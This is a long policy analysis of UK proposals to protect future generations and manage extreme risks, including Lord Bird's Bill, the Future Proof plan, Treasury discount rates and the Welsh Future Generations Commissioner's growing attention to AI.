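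For AI, the Bill's main limit was whom it covered. The long title of the 2021 Bill does not mention companies. The long title of an earlier version, which Bird introduced in January 2020, included a requirement for "companies to consider the impact of their activities" on the country's wellbeing (UK Parliament, 2020). A duty to consider is weak, but it would have applied to private AI developers.

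### How a decision on frontier AI would have fared

Suppose the Bill had become law, and the government wants an American company to build a data centre in Britain and train its next frontier model there. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. To attract the company, the technology department offers it cheap electricity and drops an announced plan to make developers submit new models to government testers before release. The company accepts and releases its model eight months later.

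Because the subsidy changes spending and dropping the plan changes policy, the department would have to publish an assessment of each or its reasons for not making one. Officials would have to look at least 25 years ahead and consider "all future generations", so they would find it hard to justify leaving out the chance that an untested model might help somebody make a biological weapon. But the assessment's conclusion has to be about the department's own wellbeing objectives. If those concern jobs, skills and carbon emissions, officials could weigh new jobs against higher electricity use, conclude that the deal is good overall, and comply with the law.

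They might not have to publish anything, because the duty does not apply to a change meant to safeguard national security. A minister could say the data centre was meant to secure computing power for the armed forces. This kind of argument is easy to make about frontier AI, since some of its worst dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, are already security matters. The Commission also had no right to investigate whether an intelligence service was following the principle.

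Parliament's joint committee would have no bill to amend, because neither decision needs a new law. It could still open an inquiry, hear from experts and publish a critical report, as other committees can today.

The Commission could also demand the department's papers, including any test results the company had shared, unless the law prevented the department from disclosing them. It could then recommend that the department restore the testing plan. If the department refused and gave a poor reason, the Commission would have to wait six months from its recommendation before investigating. It would also have to settle the terms of the investigation with the department and allow at least 28 days for comments on its draft findings before applying to the court, and by then the company would have released its model.

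The Bill let any person bring a case against a public body for breaching its wellbeing duties, within a year of the act or proposal. The judge could make any order that seemed just. In a case about dropping an AI testing rule, the judge would first have to decide whether doing so compromises the ability of future generations to meet their needs. Even AI specialists disagree about questions like that.

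The Bill would place no duty on an AI company when it trains or releases a model, because these are private acts. According to Bird's notes, private firms count as public bodies only so far as they carry out public functions, such as running government properties. An AI developer that ran part of the benefits system would be covered only for that work. The Bill would let a minister add persons to the definition of a public body, which might include AI companies, but the same clause excludes the private acts of anyone added.

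So the department would have had to give its reasons in public and defend them, and officials who expect to do that may take more care. But nobody would have had to test the model or delay its release.

### The government's reservations

The Lords debated the Bill on 25 June 2021, and nearly all of the 36 speakers liked its aims. They passed it without amendments on 4 February 2022. According to UK Parliament's page on the Bill (2022), it reached the House of Commons on 8 February, where the Conservative MP Simon Fell took it up. It lapsed when the session ended, as private members' bills do if they haven't finished by then. Parallel Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations (No. 2) Bill 2021-22* records that a companion bill Fell had introduced himself lapsed in the same way. Bird introduced a new version in July 2022, but UK Parliament's page on it (2023) lists no further progress.

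One supporter, Lord Brooke, had predicted this during the debate. He expected the minister to offer "lovely words of comfort", reject the Bill and find no time for it in the Commons.

The minister, Lord True, who had chaired a Lords committee on fairness between generations, said that the government shared the Bill's aims but doubted its means. He said that official guidance on public spending already told departments to consider the wider social value of their work, and that the government created new public bodies only where it saw a pressing need. A commission, he argued, might let departments "off the hook" by doing their long-term thinking for them. He could not see how courts would enforce duties of this kind. He also thought that commissioners with seven-year terms and legal powers might entrench one view of the future, when Parliament's role is to debate different views. In a later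 written answer, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, the government said that it had reservations about the "broad scope" of both bills and did not intend to support them.

The objection that the Bill would let departments avoid responsibility is the weakest of these, because the Bill placed its main duties on departments and would have made a minister in each one responsible for the future generations principle. The democratic objection is stronger. Lord Moylan, a Conservative, called the Bill "avowedly anti-democratic", which seems exaggerated, since a department could refuse the commissioners' recommendations if it gave reasons. But the refusal could be challenged in court, and neither the judge nor the commissioners would have to stand for election.

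The debate also gives some idea of what the law would have meant in practice. Peers often mentioned Covid-19 and spoke about children's mental health, obesity, housing, student debt, social care, plastics and, above all, climate change. Nobody mentioned artificial intelligence, although one speaker called for an inclusive digital economy.

### Criticism from effective altruists

The most thorough criticism came from people who want governments to do more about existential risk. A month after the Lords passed the Bill, the pseudonymous writer Larks and John Myers, who works on policy reform, told fellow effective altruists that it could harm the generations it was supposed to protect (*Concerns with the Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill*, 2022).

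They first question the wording. Meeting present needs "without compromising" the ability of later generations to meet theirs could be an absolute test. A public body might then have to reject a project that brought large benefits now but slight harm to future people, or even one that made future people much better off overall but slightly worse off in a single respect. Every public body would also have to report its preventative spending, but the definition is so loose that on one reading it covers almost anything a government does. They would rather measure results, because a department can spend billions on prevention without preventing anything.

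The Bill handles balancing a little better than this. Another clause tells public bodies to take account of the importance of "balancing short-term needs" with long-term ones, which would be pointless if no trade-off were allowed. This would probably not reassure Larks and Myers, who argue that it isn't enough for a sensible reader to work out what a law should mean, because opponents of a project will look for the reading that suits them and judges have no training in weighing long-term risks.

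Larks and Myers's second worry, which critics of posterity impact statements share, is that objectors would use the duties to block useful projects. They blame the Welsh Act for the cancellation of a road whose expected benefits were 2.2 times its costs. Bird's Bill, unlike the Welsh Act, would have let anyone sue. Larks and Myers add that the extra paperwork could increase existential risk by slowing the response to a new danger, as procurement rules slowed the purchase of protective equipment early in the pandemic.

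This objection applies to some AI decisions more than others. A lawsuit could delay construction of a data centre or government testing laboratory, but not a company's release of a model. If ministers had to restrict a dangerous model within days, they could probably rely on the national security exemption and skip the assessment. But a company could challenge a slower measure, such as a licensing scheme for developers, on the grounds that officials had assessed the measure's long-run effects badly.

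Larks and Myers also doubt that the national goals would have much to do with the distant future. A minister would set them after a "national conversation", which they expect articulate and well-off people to dominate with current concerns. They conclude that if the purpose is to reduce existential risk, it would be better to design an institution for that. The Lords debate supports their doubts about the goals. One peer wanted to make the restoration of collective bargaining a national goal, another asked for more attention to sport and physical activity, and a third hoped to use the Bill to end the physical punishment of children. These may be good causes, but people alive now can already campaign for them.

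Defenders of the Bill had answered some of these points before Larks and Myers wrote. Lord Thomas, a former Lord Chief Justice, agreed that vague duties are unenforceable and considered this a defect of the Welsh law. He thought Bird's Bill corrected it, because the Commission could turn a general duty into a specific recommendation that a court could enforce. This is a fair reply for the Commission's own cases, but not for lawsuits from the public, which could rest on the general duty alone. Baroness Finlay, who lives and works in Wales, thought the Welsh duties had changed how public bodies think, even though they had no such enforcement behind them. If she is right, the right to sue may have been unnecessary as well as risky.

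Another reply is that much of the critique also applies to Larks and Myers's preferred alternative. They would start from a proposal by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, for a government chief risk officer and an office for risk management. But ministers could neglect or undermine an inconvenient risk officer as easily as a commissioner. The term "extreme risk" is also open to interpretation, and an office that has to show activity can fill its time with registers and templates. Larks and Myers observe that the government's existing risk assessments served it badly against Covid-19, even though a pandemic fell well within the assessments' two-year horizon.

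The risk office still has two advantages, since it would not give anyone a new way to block a railway project, and its narrower task would make it easier to tell whether it was doing its job. The critique therefore applies most strongly to the Bill's general duties and its right to sue. Most of it does not apply to the futures and forecasting report, and Larks and Myers accept that such a report could be useful. A government could have adopted the clause on that report without the Bill's other 43 clauses.

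### What the parliamentary group achieved

The group had closed and reopened by the time Hilton reviewed its record in December 2025. One person had run it from late 2022 but had to leave in early 2024 for a family emergency, and the group had no steady funding to pay for a replacement. It came off Parliament's register in March 2024, then registered again and resumed its events in November 2025. It was inactive for most of two years in which AI policy moved quickly, and it never published a large inquiry into long-term policy-making for which it had interviewed many senior decision-makers.

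Hilton scores the group's main results on three measures. The impact rating is a judgement of how far a policy change moved towards the group's long-term goals. Attribution is the share of the useful outside work that the group did, so the figures for all the organisations involved add up to 100%. The counterfactual score is the chance that the change would not have happened without the group. Counterfactual scores can add up to far more than 100%, because if ten organisations each took an indispensable step, each can score 100%.

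| Result | Impact | Attribution | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lords committee on risk planning, and the government's promise to review its risk assessment | Medium (earlier: high) | 50% | 67% |
| Scottish Government's plans for a future generations commissioner | Low (earlier: medium) | 45% (earlier: 95%) | 95% |

These estimates come from someone who did much of the work, and nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Hilton also notes that much of the government's work on risk is not public. Still, the downward revisions make the scores more believable. The Scottish attribution fell by half because other organisations had kept pressing the issue since 2021, while the group had turned to other work.

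Judging by these figures, the group got further with its narrower aim, changing how officials assess risks, than with creating a guardian for future generations. Officials have since adopted some of the changes to risk assessment. Hilton draws a similar lesson and now leans towards specific policies over general improvements to government. Hilton thinks more work on particular risks to future generations might have achieved more, which is close to what Larks and Myers had argued three years earlier. Hilton is also inclined to think that leaving the group in 2021 did more good than staying would have, partly because of how British AI policy has developed since.

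This is one person's view, and it has a possible weakness. Few politicians would have listened to a campaign on AI in 2019, and a broad group may have been the only kind that could attract 100 of them. Hilton's other findings are harder to dispute. A government's promise changes little unless somebody follows it up, as other organisations did in this case, and technical reforms of government can take many years.

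### The Scottish commissioner bill

The Scottish result has since lost most of its remaining value. The Scottish National Party had promised a wellbeing and sustainable development law in its manifesto, and its government consulted on one in December 2023, including the idea of a commissioner. The government then decided not to legislate, preferring to reform the National Performance Framework, its existing set of national goals.

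Sarah Boyack, a Labour member of the Scottish Parliament, introduced a much milder bill than Bird's in March 2025. It would have required public bodies to give "due regard" to wellbeing and sustainable development, and created a Future Generations Commissioner to issue guidance and oversee them. According to the Scottish Parliament's *Stage 1 report on the Wellbeing and Sustainable Development (Scotland) Bill* (2025), 92% of those who answered Boyack's consultation supported the proposal at least in part. But fewer than a hundred answered, and most people who reply to such consultations already care about the subject. Some witnesses later complained to the committee that the commissioner would lack enforcement powers, while others feared that the office would duplicate existing bodies.

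The government told the committee that the bill was unnecessary and would "disproportionately burden public bodies". Boyack's timing was also unlucky, because members of the parliament had grown tired of commissioners. A review in June 2025 found that they kept proposing new ones in response to failures in public services, sometimes as "a quick win", without dealing with the causes. In September the parliament agreed not to add any new advocacy-type bodies. The review had recommended strict tests for any future proposal, whose backers would have to show that other arrangements could not do the job, that no existing public body was already doing it, that the problem was permanent, and that the office needed independence from the government.

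In December the committee declined to endorse the bill (North Edinburgh News, *Boyack 'extremely disappointed' that future generations bill voted down by committee*). The Scottish Parliament (2026) rejected its general principles by 91 votes to 25 on 22 January 2026, which ended its progress. Five weeks before the vote, Hilton had rated the impact of the Scottish plans as low, and that rating now looks too high.

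AI played almost no part in this. Boyack's main concerns were short-termism and climate targets, and the committee's report mentions the growing use of AI only as one of many reasons people gave for wanting longer-term policy. A commissioner with a narrower remit, such as extreme risks, might have been less open to the complaint about duplication, since fewer existing bodies do that work, but would still have faced the same ban on new advocacy bodies.

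## Future Proof: a risk-management plan for the UK

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience published *Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther, 2021) three weeks before the Lords debated Bird's Bill. It sets out how the UK government could protect the country from extreme risks, and Larks and Myers later preferred its plan to the Bill. Toby Ord is the philosopher whose risk estimates Shulman and Thornley use. Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther ran the think tank, and both had worked in or for government departments. Eight other specialists contributed, including Sam Hilton, who covered risk management soon after leaving the all-party group.

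Future Proof was written for officials who were about to settle departmental budgets, so most of its recommendations are small and many include a price. It concentrates on biological threats and AI, on the grounds that policymakers already gave more attention to climate change and nuclear weapons.

### How the risk assessment missed Covid-19

The UK already had a system for planning for disasters. Officials in each department assessed the risks in their field, and the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, a unit in the Cabinet Office, combined the results into the classified National Security Risk Assessment. The assessment rated each risk by its likelihood and the impact of a "reasonable worst-case scenario". For each risk, one department then led the planning.

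Lord Arbuthnot, a former defence minister, told the House of Lords in January 2023 that the head of the secretariat had said other governments saw this system as a gold standard. Yet the 2017 National Risk Register estimated that a new infectious disease other than influenza might kill up to 100 people in the UK. By the time Arbuthnot spoke, Covid-19 had killed about 211,000. Planners had ranked a pandemic among the most serious risks, but they had prepared for influenza, and their strategy did not include a lockdown.

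Ord and colleagues criticised the method as well as the estimate. The assessment tended to leave out unlikely or emerging risks, and it relied too much on recent events. *Proposal for a New ‘Three Lines of Defence’ Approach to UK Risk* (Ord, 2021), a working paper behind the plan, gives the example of volcanic ash. Officials added it to the assessment only in 2012, after two eruptions in Iceland, although records from the 1700s showed that it could happen. Relying on recent events is especially dangerous with existential risks, because nobody could learn from the first catastrophe.

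The second fault was that nobody had to check whether a department's plan was any good. Ord and colleagues therefore wanted to change who was responsible for risks as well as how officials assessed them.

### Three lines of defence

Banks and other large companies often organise risk management in three lines of defence. The people who run each part of the business manage its risks, a central office checks that they do, and independent auditors examine both. Ord and colleagues adapted this structure to government.

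The first line would be risk ownership units inside departments, each with two to six civil servants. Ord proposes eight, covering AI, biological security, extreme climate change, defence and cybersecurity, the electricity grid, research, the government's own risk management, and international work. The AI unit would have three officials in the business department and cost about £260,000 a year. Ministers would remain responsible for the risks in their departments.

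A new Office of Risk Management would form the second line, probably as an extension of the Civil Contingencies Secretariat. Its head, the Chief Risk Officer, could assign a risk to a particular minister, check the minister's plan and hold the minister to account for it. This would help with risks that fall between departments. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon, for instance, could be a matter for the business, health, home affairs or defence minister.

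The third line would be a National Extreme Risks Institute outside government. Its experts would make their own assessments, look for weaknesses in departments' plans and publish a major report alongside each National Security Risk Assessment and each spending review. Staff would have security clearance to read confidential papers. Ord and colleagues would prefer the institute to have an endowment, so that a government looking for savings could not cut its budget.

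| Part of the plan | Staff | Cost a year | Answers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight risk ownership units | 24 | £2.1 million | Ministers of their departments |
| Office of Risk Management | 11 | £1.0 million | A senior civil servant and the chair of an oversight committee |
| National Extreme Risks Institute | 13 | £1.0 million | Parliament |
| Fund for the first changes | | £4.1 million | Chief Risk Officer |
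| Total, after rounding | 48 | £8.3 million | |

The oversight committee, chaired by either the institute's head or a parliamentarian, would connect the three lines. Ord took the idea from companies, where a chief risk officer gains authority by reporting to both the chief executive and the chair of a board committee. If a Chief Risk Officer's superiors in the civil service ignored a warning, the officer could take it to someone else.

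The plan is cheap compared with the losses it is meant to prevent. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the UK more than £300 billion in 2020 alone. The new bodies would cost £8.3 million a year, so they would pay for themselves if they lowered the yearly chance of a loss that size by about one in 36,000. That calculation excludes the much larger sums departments would then have to spend on vaccines, equipment or inspectors.

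One weakness is that the Chief Risk Officer, an official, would have to hold ministers to account. Ord wants someone with "substantial clout" and vocal political support, but a prime minister could withdraw that support. Another weakness is that the institute would recommend how to manage extreme risks and then audit the result, so after a few years it would partly be judging its own advice. Ord and colleagues considered giving the audits to the National Audit Office, which checks public spending, but thought it would lack the expertise.

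Future Proof also proposes few staff for a subject as large as AI. Besides the three officials in the AI unit, the Office of Risk Management and the institute would each have one AI specialist, paid about £50,000 a year. These five people could make sure that somebody in government had a plan, but they could hardly test frontier models themselves.

### What the plan would do about AI

Ord and colleagues divided the dangers of AI into misuse, accidents and structural risks, such as the concentration of power in a few companies and states. They also treated a human-level system that did not share human objectives as an extreme risk, and cited a survey in which the median expert expected human-level AI by 2040. They made five recommendations on AI itself and three more on defence and research.

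| Recommendation | Estimated cost a year |
|---|---|
| Track progress in AI and its effects on society | £600,000 |
| Bring technical AI specialists into Parliament and the civil service | £1.5 million |
| Keep AI out of the systems that control nuclear weapons, and persuade other countries to do the same | none given |
| Test the government's computer and AI systems for weaknesses throughout their working lives | £200,000 |
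| Bring the Ministry of Defence's definition of lethal autonomous weapons into line with other countries' | none given |
| Create a Defence Software Safety Authority for military systems that use AI | £5 million |
| Give researchers free computing power for AI safety and socially beneficial uses | £35 million |
| Spend more on technical AI safety research | none given |

The figures are rough. The working paper puts the Defence Software Safety Authority at £538,000 a year, about a tenth of the published estimate. The £8.3 million for the three lines already includes about £2.2 million for the first two items in the table, so the totals overlap.

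Computing power makes up most of the cost. Ord and colleagues argued that universities could no longer afford the machines that many recent advances depended on, and that research was therefore shifting towards companies' short-term aims. The grants they proposed would have paid for work on alignment, which means getting a system to pursue the goals its makers intend, and on ways to inspect how a model reaches its answers.

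The recommendation on nuclear weapons is the most direct attempt to prevent a catastrophe. Automation in the systems that detect an attack or transmit orders could increase the risk of an accidental launch, and Ord and colleagues saw no benefit large enough to justify that risk. The change to the definition of autonomous weapons matters because the ministry called a system autonomous only if it could understand "higher-level intent", and no weapon in development came close to that. Any policy the ministry adopted on autonomous weapons would therefore not have applied to any weapon in development.

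Future Proof's recommendations on AI concern only what the government knows, buys or pays for. None would have made a private company test a model, share its results or wait before releasing it. Ord and colleagues did want to require companies that make DNA to order to screen each request for dangerous pathogens, but in 2021 they may have thought it too early to write similar rules for AI. DNA screening would also give some protection against the misuse of AI, because someone who got a recipe for a pathogen from a chatbot would still need the DNA to make it.

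Suppose the three lines were in place and a company found that its new model could help a novice make a biological weapon. If the company told the government, the Chief Risk Officer could decide within days which minister was responsible, and the Office could demand a plan. Bird's commissioners would have to wait six months before they could investigate a refusal. If the company told nobody, the government's specialists might not find out until after the company released the model.

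### Future generations and the discount rate

None of the recommendations creates a guardian for future generations. Ord and colleagues mostly argue that the UK should insure its present population against disaster, much as Shulman and Thornley do. The plan addresses people not yet born through a recommendation about the Green Book, the Treasury's guide to judging whether a public project is worth its cost. Ord and colleagues wanted the Treasury to treat children and grandchildren fairly by changing the discount rate, the percentage by which officials reduce the value of a benefit for each year it is delayed.

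HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), the guidance that accompanies the Green Book of February 2026, starts from a rate of 3.5% and builds it up as follows:

pure time preference + catastrophic risk + (μ × growth) = 0.5% + 1.0% + (1.0 × 2.0%) = 3.5%

Pure time preference is impatience, the wish to have a good thing sooner. The allowance for catastrophic risk covers unpredictable events that could prevent the benefit from arriving. The last part reflects an expectation that people will grow 2% richer each year, so an extra pound will matter less to them. The symbol μ stands for how quickly the value of an extra pound to people falls as their consumption rises.

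Because nobody knows these values far ahead, the rate falls to 3% after 30 years and 2.5% after 75. A benefit of £1 million that arrives in 100 years is therefore worth

£1,000,000 ÷ (1.035³⁰ × 1.03⁴⁵ × 1.025²⁵) ≈ £50,800

today. Ord and colleagues wanted to set pure time preference at zero. The Treasury already publishes a set of rates that does this, and officials must use it for a second calculation when a project's effects last more than 50 years. On those rates, the same benefit is worth about £77,400, or roughly half as much again. Impatience alone thus takes away about £26,600 of what the Treasury would otherwise count.

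The rates may change again. Mark Freeman and Ben Groom's *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026), an independent report commissioned by the Treasury, recommends lower rates for ordinary projects and much lower ones for "social insurance", meaning projects that help most when society is in severe trouble. Its recommendations are not in themselves Treasury policy.

| Set of rates | Years 0–30 | Years 31–75 | Years 76–125 | £1 million in 100 years is worth |
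|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official rates, February 2026 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | £50,800 |
| Official rates without pure time preference | 3.0% | 2.57% | 2.14% | £77,400 |
| Official rates for health and lives | 1.5% | 1.286% | 1.071% | £275,800 |
| Freeman and Groom, ordinary projects | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.25% | £77,800 |
| Freeman and Groom, social insurance | 1.5% | 1.0% | 0.75% | £339,200 |

Freeman and Groom's ordinary rates give almost the result that Ord and colleagues wanted, but for different reasons. They keep pure time preference at 0.5% and would abolish the second calculation, which leaves it out. Their rates are lower mainly because they expect slower economic growth and allow for rare economic disasters. They would rather officials published a project's undiscounted benefits year by year, so that ministers could debate fairness between generations separately. This is reasonable if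 ministers hold that debate, but publishing the figures would not require them to.

The two proposals are closer on disasters. Ord and colleagues objected that the Treasury's formula assumes future people will be richer, when a catastrophe could leave them far poorer and make each pound more valuable. The social insurance rate is meant to deal with this. Freeman and Groom's examples are pandemic preparedness and measures against the largest terrorist attacks. A department would have to persuade the Treasury that its project qualified. A programme to prevent AI-assisted attacks on hospitals or the power supply could plausibly qualify.

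The official discount rate for health also matters, because a disaster-prevention programme would mostly save lives. This rate leaves out the growth term, since richer people do not value an extra year of life less. If a department valued lives saved a century from now at £1 million before discounting, it would count them as about £276,000 today, over five times as much as an ordinary benefit of the same size. Freeman and Groom would abolish this separate rate and instead let the value of health rise over time, which they expect to give a similar result.

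The discount rate may hardly matter for AI, though. If a catastrophe could happen within ten years, removing pure time preference raises the present value of a £1 million benefit a decade away only from about £709,000 to £744,000. Since 2018, HM Treasury has also limited these calculations to 125 years. Most of the people the longtermist argument depends on would live after that, so changing the rate would not add them to the calculation.

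### The Lords committee's version

The House of Lords had appointed a committee on risk planning in October 2020, with help from the all-party group. Arbuthnot chaired it, and two of its members, Lord Rees and Lord Browne, had publicly endorsed *Future Proof*. The committee heard 85 witnesses, took evidence on AI and other dangers, and read a classified version of the National Security Risk Assessment. It concluded in its report, *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), that much of the secrecy was unnecessary and kept out experts who could have corrected mistakes.

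The committee defined extreme risks more broadly than Future Proof had. An event could qualify if it caused widespread damage and significant loss of life in a single region, so a dam failure might count as well as a pandemic. The broad definition probably made the committee's report useful to more people. But an office using it could spend all its time on floods and power cuts, which happen more often, and never work on risks to humanity as a whole.

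The committee's main proposal was an Office for Preparedness and Resilience, led by a Government Chief Risk Officer. The office would set standards, commission research and audit departments, at arm's length from ministers. This would combine the second and third lines of defence in one body. Ord and colleagues wanted their Chief Risk Officer to assign duties to ministers from inside the system, whereas the committee's would mainly put pressure on them from outside.

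Sir Oliver Letwin, a former cabinet minister, gave the committee its best argument for an independent body. He thought a minister for resilience would be powerless, because they could not persuade the chancellor to spend money on something that was not happening instead of something that was. An independent body could at least embarrass the government every year. The committee also wanted a spending target for resilience, and blamed the Green Book's discount rates for discouraging investment in prevention.

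The committee recommended that the risk assessment look five years ahead instead of two, with a 15-year assessment for slow-moving, unlikely and especially serious risks. Fifteen years is shorter than the 25 in Bird's Bill but long enough to make officials consider AI systems more capable than today's. Officials would also reassess fast-changing risks more than once a year, which is arguably more important for AI than the longer horizon.

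### What the government accepted and refused

In March 2022, the Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* accepted many of the 30 recommendations, agreed with others "in principle" and refused two. The government had already set up a ministerial committee to oversee resilience, and it promised an annual parliamentary debate on the risk assessment, training for ministers and a new biological security strategy.

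The government put off the two most important ideas, the Office for Preparedness and Resilience and the Chief Risk Officer, for "further consideration" after a review of crisis management and the public inquiry into Covid-19. It worried that a new office could weaken the accountability of the people who manage risks, the same objection Lord True had raised to Bird's commission. The objection has some force against an outside body that takes over a department's planning, but less against Ord and colleagues' design, which would name the minister responsible for each risk.

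The Treasury's finance specialists were already working on a cross-government risk management strategy and hoped to have a head of the risk management profession in place by April 2022. Such a person can improve training and standards but has far less authority than an official who can tell a minister that a plan is inadequate. The government agreed that resilience needed investment but did not commit to a spending target or address the criticism of discounting.

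Officials did change the risk assessment. They agreed to describe several scenarios for a risk where a single scenario would mislead, to update entries continuously and to look up to five years ahead where they could. They kept a two-year horizon for malicious risks because they considered longer forecasts too uncertain. Chronic risks, which build up slowly, would get a separate assessment.

AI risks don't fit neatly into these categories. Misuse is malicious, so officials would assess it over two years. An accident could be assessed over five years, while a gradual loss of human control looks more like a chronic risk. One frontier model could be involved in all three, and the official who assessed a cyberattack might never meet the one who assessed the long-term trend.

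One of the two refusals concerned paying volunteers for lost work. The other is also relevant to AI. The committee wanted a legal duty on organisations that run critical infrastructure, including private companies, to publish audited plans for keeping services going in an emergency. The government replied that departments already worked closely with these organisations and encouraged such plans. A government that would not impose this duty on power companies, which it already regulated, was unlikely at the time to impose duties on AI developers.

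The committee ceased to exist when its report came out, so none of its members had the job of pressing for more. The full House debated the report 13 months later.

### From the Resilience Framework to the 2025 plan

The government responded more fully in the Resilience Framework of December 2022. By then it had split the Civil Contingencies Secretariat into one unit for immediate crises and another for longer-term resilience, so that emergencies would not keep diverting staff from preparation. The framework also created a Head of Resilience in the Cabinet Office and promised Parliament an annual statement on risk. The Head of Resilience was a weaker version of the proposed Chief Risk Officer, able to promote good practice across government but not to assign risks to ministers, and without a second line of reporting to an independent committee.

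In July 2024, the first report of the Covid-19 Inquiry renewed the case for an independent body. The inquiry's chair, Baroness Hallett, recommended a UK-wide statutory body to advise governments on emergencies, assess their preparedness and consult outside experts and charities. It would be similar to the Lords committee's office and do most of what the National Extreme Risks Institute would have done, but would have no special duty to study existential risk. Hallett also wanted governments to use red teams, groups that attack a plan to find its faults, as Ord and colleagues had suggested at a cost of £800,000 a year.

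Hallett disagreed with *Future Proof* about the first line of defence. For emergencies that affect the whole of society, she recommended that the Cabinet Office take over the lead from individual departments. Covid-19 supports her view, since the health department could not plan for closed schools and a halted economy by itself. A severe AI incident would probably also spread beyond one department's remit, from a company's servers to banks, hospitals and the police. Ord's AI unit in the business department might have understood the technology well but struggled to run the response.

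In July 2025 the government published a Resilience Action Plan, which kept the work in the Cabinet Office and the departments and did not create Hallett's independent body. The third line of defence is therefore the part of the structure the government is furthest from adopting, even though a parliamentary committee and a public inquiry both asked for something like it. This is possibly because an independent auditor is the part most likely to embarrass ministers.

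The recommendations on AI fared better, though the government mostly carried them out in other forms. It now has far more technical expertise than Ord and colleagues asked for, above all in the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models. It has also funded public supercomputers for researchers, such as Isambard-AI in Bristol, though these serve many kinds of research besides safety. In 2022 the Ministry of Defence promised to keep the UK's nuclear weapons under human political control however it used AI. That is weaker than keeping AI out of nuclear command altogether, because a human leader could still act on a false warning from an automated system. In October 2024 the government issued voluntary guidance for companies on DNA screening, which Ord and colleagues had wanted to make mandatory.

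The 2023 National Risk Register listed AI as a chronic risk, along with climate change and antimicrobial resistance, and gave disinformation and lost economic competitiveness as examples of the harm it might do. The 2025 register focused on acute risks, which are sudden events such as attacks and floods. The government covered AI more fully in a separate Chronic Risks Analysis, published with the Resilience Action Plan.

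Putting AI among the chronic risks encourages departments to think beyond the next two years, as critics of the old assessment wanted. The drawback is that the register gives acute risks, not chronic ones, a worst-case scenario and a rating for likelihood and impact, which planners use to decide what to prepare for. The break-in at Hugging Face was a sudden event, and to prepare for a worse one, a government would need a scenario and a plan as well as a long-term analysis.

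## The Welsh commissioner takes up AI

Wales's Future Generations Commissioner has advised public bodies since 2016. Lord Bird wanted a similar guardian for the whole UK and modelled his Bill on the Act under which the commissioner works. Derek Walker, the second commissioner, made AI one of the office's concerns in 2023, and in November 2026 he asked the Welsh Government to stop approving new AI data centres. Wales is therefore a practical test of how a body built for sustainable development deals with AI.

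### What the commissioner can do

The Act applies to 55 public bodies, including the Welsh Government, councils and health boards. Each must set its own well-being objectives and pursue them in line with the sustainable development principle. The objectives must serve seven national goals: a Wales that is prosperous, resilient, healthier, more equal and globally responsible, with cohesive communities and a thriving culture and Welsh language.

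None of the Act's goals is about technology. The Act defines "resilient" mainly in terms of healthy ecosystems rather than the ability to withstand catastrophes. The globally responsible goal is more useful for AI, because under it public bodies should consider whether their actions could contribute to well-being in the rest of the world. A body that took this seriously could ask whether it should buy from a company with poor safety practices.

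Section 19 of the Act lets the commissioner advise public bodies and encourage them to work together. Walker's office explains in its *Future Generations Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026) that he may also advise anyone else he thinks is taking, or wants to take, steps towards the goals. An AI company could qualify, but it would be free to ignore his advice.

Section 20 lets the commissioner review how a public body applies the Act and make recommendations. The body must take all reasonable steps to follow them unless it has a good reason not to or decides on another course, and it must publish its response. *Wales Must Act Now on Energy for People and Planet* (Business News Wales, 2026) calls this his strongest power. According to the office's *Annual report 2023-2024*, a review cannot overturn a decision a body has already made, and the commissioner cannot take up individual cases. The Act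 also does not let him ask a court for an order, as Bird's commissioners could have done.

### AI in the office's work since 2023

Walker took office in March 2023 and spent most of the year deciding what to work on. His team consulted more than 1,400 people and studied 17 reports on future trends. The result was *Cymru Can* (2023), the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales's strategy up to 2030. Its five missions cover the Act, climate and nature, health, culture and the Welsh language, and the economy. Food and AI became "areas of focus" that cut across all five, and food came first.

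The strategy's passage on AI takes up less than a page. Walker's team wrote that Wales had a skills gap and lacked infrastructure and, in some fields, data. Almost one in five people in Wales lacked basic digital skills, the highest share of any UK region. People over 75 were the most likely to be excluded, while automation threatened younger people and women more. The team also saw "huge potential" for AI in healthcare, transport, education and energy management. They wanted safeguards for transparency and accountability, so that AI systems would put human rights, fairness and social well-being first.

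For the next two years the office concentrated on food. Its annual reports for 2023–24 and 2024–25 each have a chapter on food and none on AI, although Walker's foreword to the first lists AI among the long-term issues that matter to future generations. The office published the *Future Generations Report 2025* in May 2025. The commissioner must publish one every five years, a year before a Welsh general election, and it is the office's main chance to tell every public body what to change. A summary by Wrexham Council, one of those bodies, groups the report's 50 recommendations under climate and nature, health, culture and language, food, and the economy, with no separate heading for AI. The next report is due in 2029.

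AI became a higher priority in July 2026, when the annual report for 2025–26 listed "AI & the Future" as one of two critical focuses, alongside food. The AI chapter is about three pages long and the food chapter about five. Walker's own summary of the year, *A year of impact, powering change*, covers rivers, community energy, preventive healthcare, culture, wages and school vegetables but not AI, so he apparently had no results on AI to report. In the same month he sent the new Welsh Government a briefing on the Act, *Cymru Can: The Long View* (2026), which mentions AI once, in brackets, as an example of what the economy mission covers.

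The office's work on food shows what it can achieve when it concentrates on a subject. By Walker's account, this work helped secure a government commitment to a national food strategy. The number of councils in a scheme to put Welsh vegetables in school meals rose from six to 18, and the office encouraged 15 councils to plan how to keep their areas fed in a crisis. Walker could get these results because councils buy school meals and Welsh ministers decide how to support farmers. Public bodies in Wales also buy and use AI, so similar work on how they use it could succeed, but they have no comparable influence over how companies develop it.

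Most of the office's work is advice and training. In 2025–26 it gave expert advice 492 times, which would average about nine times per public body if all the advice had gone to public bodies. It also held 34 events that reached more than 2,000 people, and expanded Hwb Dyfodol, a network for people in Wales who study future trends, to more than 90 members. These figures cover all subjects, not just AI.

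Walker reorganised his staff in 2023–24 so that more of them could help public bodies apply the Act. Two of his directors accompanied him when he gave evidence to the Welsh Parliament, the Senedd, in February 2026 (Equality and Social Justice Committee, 2026). One was responsible for implementing the Act, and the other for strategic planning, climate and nature. People with this background can tell whether a council has thought about the effects of automation on its workforce, but they would need outside help to judge whether a developer had tested a model properly.

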